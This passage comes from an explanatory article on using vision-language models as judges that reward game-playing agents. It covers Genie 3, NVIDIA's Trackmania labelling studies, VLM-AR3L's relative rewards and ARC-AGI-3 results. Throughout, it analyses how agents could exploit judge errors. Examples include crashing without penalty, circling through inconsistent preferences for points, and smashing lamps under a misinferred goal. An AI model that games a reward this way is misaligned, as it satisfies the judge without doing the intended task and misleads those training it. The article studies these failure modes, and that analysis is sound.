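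The team repeated the procedure in Genie 3, a model that generates 3D scenes from text or images and lets an agent move around in them. The agent trained in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, which it hadn't trained on. The Gemini judge again scored the training attempts, and a generated scene has no ordinary game software that could check the result independently.

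Without training on game recordings, two versions of Gemini completed only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of the team's test tasks. Gemini can still be useful as a judge because, like the people who compared Atari clips, it only has to recognise good play.

The task setter also uses the judge's scores to decide what the agent should practise, so an error by the judge can affect the choice of tasks as well as the reward. If the judge overrates the agent's attempts at crafting, the task setter may move on before the agent has learned to craft. If it underrates them, the agent may keep practising something it can already do.

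The SIMA Team acknowledges that the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks that require it to check whether it has reached its goal. A judge would also have the most video to watch on these tasks, which are much longer than those on the fixed list.

### Judges that miss the crash

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. Two studies from NVIDIA in August 2026 show how badly such a model can judge a game. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) showed several of these models short sequences from the racing game Trackmania and asked whether the car was in the middle of the road, whether it was moving forward, and whether it was hitting a barrier. A person had labelled the same 5,500 frames, about four and a half minutes of play.

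The results for the barrier question, with the larger images, were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Reported hits that were real | Real hits found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 56.8 | 91.7 | 70.4 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 94.6 | 75.0 | 43.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 87.9 | 44.6 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 89.7 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 88.7 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

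The F1 score combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are high. Accuracy is misleading here because the car was hitting a barrier in only about 11 percent of frames, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 89 percent of the time. Nemotron3-Omni answered "no" almost every time. If its answers were used to penalise crashes, an agent could crash with almost no penalty.

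ChatGPT-5.4 found most of the hits, but more than 40% of the hits it reported were false. An agent trained on those answers would often lose points for driving normally. It was the best model overall, but its terms of service forbid using its output to train other AI systems. When Schmid and Frosio reduced the images from 512 to 128 pixels across, its F1 score on barriers fell to 31.2.

When asked whether the car was moving forward, Nemotron2-12B answered "yes" almost every time and was right 87 percent of the time, because the car was nearly always moving forward. A reward based on these answers would be almost constant, so an agent would learn nothing from it.

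The models' explanations reveal other mistakes. In Wreckfest, a game about crashing cars, a critical damage warning from earlier collisions stayed on the screen. Nemotron2-12B cited the warning as evidence that the car was hitting a barrier at that moment. Qwen3.5 recognised that the damage was older but missed the contact with the barrier. The Seaquest reward model had similarly relied on the score display.

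Schmid and Frosio found that they could improve the labels by combining each model's answers to all three questions:

label for barriers = w₁ × middle + w₂ × forward + w₃ × barrier + b

They fitted the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant b to some of the human labels. This raised Nemotron3-Omni's F1 score on barriers from 0.4 to 67.4. Its own answers about barriers were nearly useless, so most of the improvement must have come from the other two questions. For example, a car that isn't in the middle of the road is more likely to be hitting a barrier.

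That works on ordinary driving, but it could fail as a reward. A skilled driver often drives close to the edge of a bend without touching anything. A label based mainly on the car's position would penalise this, even if it matched the human labels well on the original recordings.

In a companion study, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), Schmid and Frosio used such labels to train a driving agent. Qwen3.5 labelled about 21 minutes of human play. The agent learned to imitate this play, given a target for each of the three measures over the next 1.5 seconds. Changing the targets should let a user change how the agent drives.

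The agent spent 43 percent of its time in the middle of the road when the researchers asked it to maximise that time, and 37 percent when they asked it to minimise it. They count this as a success. But an agent trained by plain imitation, with no target, spent 45 percent of its time there, slightly more than the agent asked to maximise it. The imitation agent also hit barriers less often, 5 percent of the time against 9 and 11 percent for the agent given a target.

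Bad labels may not have been the cause, because the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of too little training data. The targets had a clear effect at the first bend but much less later in the lap, when small errors had taken the car into situations that were rare in the recordings. Schmid and Frosio suggest collecting more data, including the agent's own driving.

### Rewarding progress since a moment ago

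In *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model compares pairs of game images and chooses the one closer to a written goal, such as milking a cow. As in Motif, these choices train a model that supplies the reward.

A reward model of this kind gives each image a value, which Chen and colleagues call an *absolute reward*. The researchers keep updating the model as the agent reaches new situations, and the values it gives to familiar images can change a great deal. Standing near a cow, for example, may receive a high value early in training and a much lower one later. VLM-AR3L addresses this inconsistency, which comes from the reward model changing during training, not from a judge giving different answers to the same question.

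Their remedy is to add a *relative reward*, based on whether the current image looks closer to the goal than one from a few steps earlier. A second network estimates the probability p⁺ that the current image is better. The researchers then swap the images and ask again, which gives the probability p⁻ that the earlier one is better. With a threshold τ, the relative reward is

+1 if p⁺ > τ and p⁻ < 1 − τ

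−1 if p⁻ > τ and p⁺ < 1 − τ

0 otherwise

If τ is 0.8, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 earn a point, but 0.9 and 0.6 earn nothing because the network's two answers are inconsistent. The final reward is a weighted average of the absolute and relative rewards.

The relative reward also gives an agent no reason to stand still. With an absolute reward, an agent next to a cow can collect a high reward at every step without milking it. If nothing changes between the two images, a well-trained relative network should rate neither image higher and give zero.

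The relative reward can also be exploited if the network's preferences are circular. If it prefers image B to A, C to B, and A to C, an agent can go round all three indefinitely and earn 3 points per lap, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Potential-based shaping, which gives every state a fixed value, would prevent this.

Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage for circular tasks. One of their tests required an agent to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No fixed set of values can make every clockwise step an improvement, and the agent with only an absolute reward failed, while the agent with a relative reward succeeded. In other tasks, a relative reward could reward an agent for going in circles without making progress.

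The combined reward was tested on four Minecraft tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that uses only an absolute reward. The last column is for a dense reward written by hand.

| Task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Milk a cow | 50 | 95 | 38 |
| Shear a sheep | 47 | 70 | 67 |
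| Hunt a cow | 29 | 52 | 58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method can outperform carefully designed rewards. It was clearly better than them for milking, but slightly worse for hunting and clearly worse for fighting. Each figure comes from three training runs, with five test attempts each, using the best version of the agent from each run, so small differences mean little. The advantage over RL-VLM-F is more convincing because it appears in all four tasks.

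The judgements behind these rewards were often wrong. Of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most consistent results, choosing the right image in 76 to 82 percent of pairs from the Minecraft tasks. Gemma 3 was right about half the time, no better than chance. Training can average out random mistakes, as a vote among human judges can, but not a consistent one, such as always preferring a close-up of a cow.

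### Games that come without instructions

In all these methods, a person still chooses the goal or tells a model what kind of goal to set. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that an agent might instead infer a common-sense goal from many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026, comes close to testing this ability. The games have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

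People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out, the best leading AI model scored 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation reported a score of 30.16 percent for that model. Then, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
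| ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the games and manages the information the model receives. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company, so the foundation uses it for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps from earlier in a game. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference comes from the harness, not from an improvement in the model.

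Even the lower score is a large increase from less than 1 percent six months earlier. It is no longer plausible that AI models can't work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. A model with this ability could be a better source of rewards than one that needs a person to explain each game.

But an agent can win a game even if its goal is stated incorrectly. Suppose a player wins by lighting every lamp in a room. A model might infer that the goal is to leave no lamp dark. The two goals are the same as long as nobody can remove a lamp. If an agent trained on the second goal reached a room where it could smash the lamps, it could get its full reward by smashing them all instead of lighting them.

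During the benchmark, a player that wrongly guesses the goal is to smash the lamps doesn't advance, and can try something else. If a designer turns that guess into a reward, an agent is rewarded for smashing the lamps, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Catching the mistake would require the original game to keep checking the result, and an open world may have no such check.

As on Atari, training also tends to find a judge's mistakes, even rare ones. A judge that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 failing strategies would look almost perfect in an ordinary test. But an agent that tried 5,000 failing strategies independently would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one that the judge accepts, and training would then reinforce that strategy.

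ARC-AGI-3's games also have a definite winning condition, even if the player doesn't know it at first. A Minecraft task like "Build a house in the style of the village" has no hidden rule to discover, and people may disagree about the result. A more direct test of an inferred goal would be to train a new agent for a long time with that goal as the reward, then check whether the agent still wins by the game's own rules.
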